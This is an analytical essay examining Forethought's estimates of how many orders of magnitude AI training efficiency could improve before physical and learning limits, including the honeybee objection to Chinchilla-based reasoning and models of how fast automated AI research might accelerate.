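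Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use Landauer's limit, the least energy an ordinary computer can use to erase one bit of information, to calculate that such computers could do at most about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for roughly six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement. No comparable law sets a minimum amount of computation for learning, so they use the human brain as a reference point for software.

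### From a training run to a human lifetime

Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, or about 10^15 a second for 30 years. It assumes that the first AI able to take over all AI research will need a training run of 10^28 operations and will get as much done per operation as a human expert. The AI would then have used 10,000 times as much computation as a person to reach the same level, so training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning.

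The first number depends on rough estimates of how fast the brain computes, and the second is a guess about a future model. Forethought therefore widens its estimate of the gap to between two and six orders of magnitude.

The gap depends heavily on the size of the training run. Six months earlier, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill had assumed 10^29 operations, their projection for GPT-6, and so got a gap of five orders of magnitude. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but the largest training runs anywhere are only approaching 10^27 operations. If a run of that size were enough to automate AI research, the gap would be three orders of magnitude.

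If the 10^24 figure is roughly right, the brain shows that learning this efficient is possible, but not that it is possible on AI chips. Evolution developed the brain's hardware together with its way of learning. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to find methods that suit those chips and their limits, such as how fast they can move data in and out of memory.

### Learning better than a brain

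Forethought then estimates how much more efficiently an ideal system could learn than a person does.

| Source of improvement | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of a given size | 10 times | 100,000 times | A rule for language models, applied to the brain |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 times | 10 times | Rough guess from how experts spend their time |
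| Better teaching material | 3 times | 300 times | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 times | 100 times | Guess |
| Going beyond the most able people | 3 times | 10 times | Guess from differences between people |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 times | 30 times | Guess |
| Better communication than language allows | 3 times | 10 times | Guess |

The largest item comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which Forethought treats as its parameters. If a person takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years, the total is about 10^9 pieces, or one for every 100,000 synapses. By this rule, the brain is far too large for the amount of experience it gets. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a system with the right balance of parameters and data could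 perform as well with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

There are sensible reasons for the other items, but no data to determine their size. For instance, signals travel slowly through the brain, and each synapse adjusts using only local information, whereas a training algorithm can adjust all of a model's parameters together. Evolution also leaves clumsy designs in place, such as a nerve in giraffes that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. These limitations make it likely that a better learning algorithm exists, but they don't show whether it would be three times as efficient or 30 times.

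Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high figures gives 14, which Forethought cut to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some items may count the same gain twice. For example, a person who studied only relevant material would already be getting more useful experience. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16.

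Davidson and colleagues earlier estimated 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, using the larger training run and allowing 4 to 12 of these for learning better than a brain. The midpoint, about 13, is also the figure in Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*. The two ranges are similar because they share most of the same guesses, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either.

Forethought means these figures as room for training more capable models with the same compute. The room for training equally capable models with less compute must be smaller, because 16 orders of magnitude of savings would cut a training run of 10^28 operations to 10^12, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a minute. The simplest version of the feedback loop, in which efficiency gains only add more copies of equally able researchers, could therefore run out of room much earlier than one in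 which the researchers also become more intelligent.

### The honeybee objection

James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts the part of the estimate that rests on Chinchilla scaling. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast episode, he and Davidson discussed how, if the rule applied to brains, the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

A honeybee has about a million neurons, and a person has roughly 86 billion. Perhaps a brain as small as a bee's could become an expert researcher given enough time, but the Chinchilla rule is very weak evidence that it could. DeepMind derived the rule from transformers learning to predict text, none of which had anything like the brain's ratio of experience to size. The figure of one piece of data a second is also arbitrary. A second of sight and sound contains far more information than one word, so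 people's shortage of data may be much smaller than the calculation implies.

Forethought's paper accepted that the brain might follow a completely different rule, but still found it very plausible that people get too little experience for the size of their brains, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. That is a reasonable argument for some gain, but it doesn't show whether the gain would be a factor of 10 or 100,000.

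Without this item, the other six multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, and adding the gap to human learning gives 5 to 15. Forethought had taken four orders of magnitude off its high figure, and if the same cut still applies, the range is 5 to 11. The low end hardly changes because the item contributed only a factor of ten there, but a limit more than 11 orders of magnitude away becomes much harder to defend. In Forethought's simulation, ten years of progress fit into one only when the limit was more than ten orders of magnitude away, so Tillman's objection mainly weakens the case for the most extreme outcomes.

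### What the range means in years

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats 6 to 16 orders of magnitude as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. That pace included a rapidly growing stock of chips. Forethought attributes half of it to software, which implies that software improved about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the same range equals 12 to 32 years of software progress. If algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year when training runs stay the same size, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the low end equals about 29 years of progress.

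Even the low end would be a huge change. Forethought cites an estimate by Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many copies of its AI, with each copy thinking four times as fast and being considerably more capable. On that estimate, a company that started with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts would end up with 30 million. The gap in ability between each of them and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one.

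Nobody has directly measured an improvement that large. The 700-fold saving in the compute needed to match GPT-2 is a little under three orders of magnitude, and even the 22,000-fold gain from a fitted formula is less than a fortieth of a million-fold gain. Forethought cites this lack of precedent as a reason to doubt its own range. But past improvements are a poor guide to the limit, because we can't tell from them how much researchers have missed. Many also depended on scale, which Forethought counts as weak evidence against projecting future gains from past ones.

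### Components close to their limits

For some parts of AI development, the remaining room for improvement is small and much easier to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels that already run at half of their maximum efficiency, which can only double. They contrast these low ceilings with algorithms that have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, expects only limited gains from automating research as a whole. In a podcast interview described by InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, he estimated that companies use their chips for discovery at about 35% of the best possible efficiency, and that full automation might raise this to 90%. He expects that to produce one large jump, similar to the step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its reasoning model o3, after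 which a shortage of chips would again limit progress.

Going from 35% to 90% is a 2.6-fold gain. It would help a company get more discoveries from its chips, but we can't infer from it how much each discovery could improve the algorithms. McGrew's argument is therefore mostly about a shortage of experiments, and it could still hold if many orders of magnitude of improvement were possible but the company found them slowly.

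A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, and faster kernels would provide only one of them. Most of the rest would have to come from new learning algorithms and better data, and nobody knows how large those gains could be.

Current methods may also reach their limit before the hardware does. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), Patel asked for the likeliest technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, said it depends on how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best "learner you could have on a chip". If the gap is large, tuning today's methods could stop producing gains while the chips are still capable of much more. Automated researchers would then have to invent a different kind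 of learner, and in tests so far, AI has been much better at tuning than at inventing.

### A brief spurt or a long run

The distance to the limit can matter as much as r. Suppose r is 1.5 when AI takes over the research, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. The limit might be three orders of magnitude away (about ten doublings) or twelve (about forty). r might fall steadily to zero along the way, as in Forethought's simulation, or stay at 1.5 until the improvements suddenly run out.

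| Distance to the limit | What happens to r | Fastest doubling | Efficiency gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | Falls steadily | 17 days | About 500 times |
| 3 orders of magnitude | Stays at 1.5, then progress stops | 4 days | About 1,000 times |
| 12 orders of magnitude | Falls steadily | 5 days | About 70 million times |
| 12 orders of magnitude | Stays at 1.5, then progress stops | 5 minutes | About a trillion times |

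When r falls steadily, it drops below one a third of the way to the limit. With the near limit, this happens after a tenfold gain in efficiency, and progress never reaches twice its starting speed. The ninth doubling takes almost three months and the tenth more than a year. With the far limit, progress accelerates until efficiency has risen about 10,000-fold, and reaches more than six times its starting speed.

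A limit that works this way also makes the last part of the range practically unreachable. In the case with the far limit, efficiency rises by almost nine orders of magnitude in a little over two years, but the next doubling takes another two years. Even if 12 orders of magnitude are possible in principle, the company might never get most of the last three.

If progress stops suddenly at the limit, it doesn't slow down beforehand. The company reaches the near limit after 4.4 months, while progress is at its fastest, and would reach the far limit only about two weeks later. In practice, nobody could train an AI model and put it to work quickly enough for a doubling in five minutes. Some other constraint would slow progress first, so the last row mainly shows that the growth model breaks down if r stays at 1.5 for 40 doublings.

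Forethought says its assumption that r falls steadily could easily be wrong in either direction. r might fall early, while efficiency is still far from the limit, if many of the remaining improvements require enormous experiments that the company can't run. Or r might not fall until efficiency is within a factor of ten of the limit.

The amount of room left also affects whether progress accelerates at all. Forethought lowered its central estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2 because it expected developers to use up some of the available improvements before AI takes over the research. It assumed the limit was ten orders of magnitude away, so r would fall by 0.17 with each order of magnitude gained, and it expected a gain of about three by 2030. If the limit were only six orders of magnitude away, the same reasoning would lower r to about 0.85, and automated research would slow down from the start.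 Forethought's simulation omits this connection because it draws r and the distance to the limit independently. It therefore pairs a high r with a near limit, and a low r with a distant one, more often than this reasoning would suggest.
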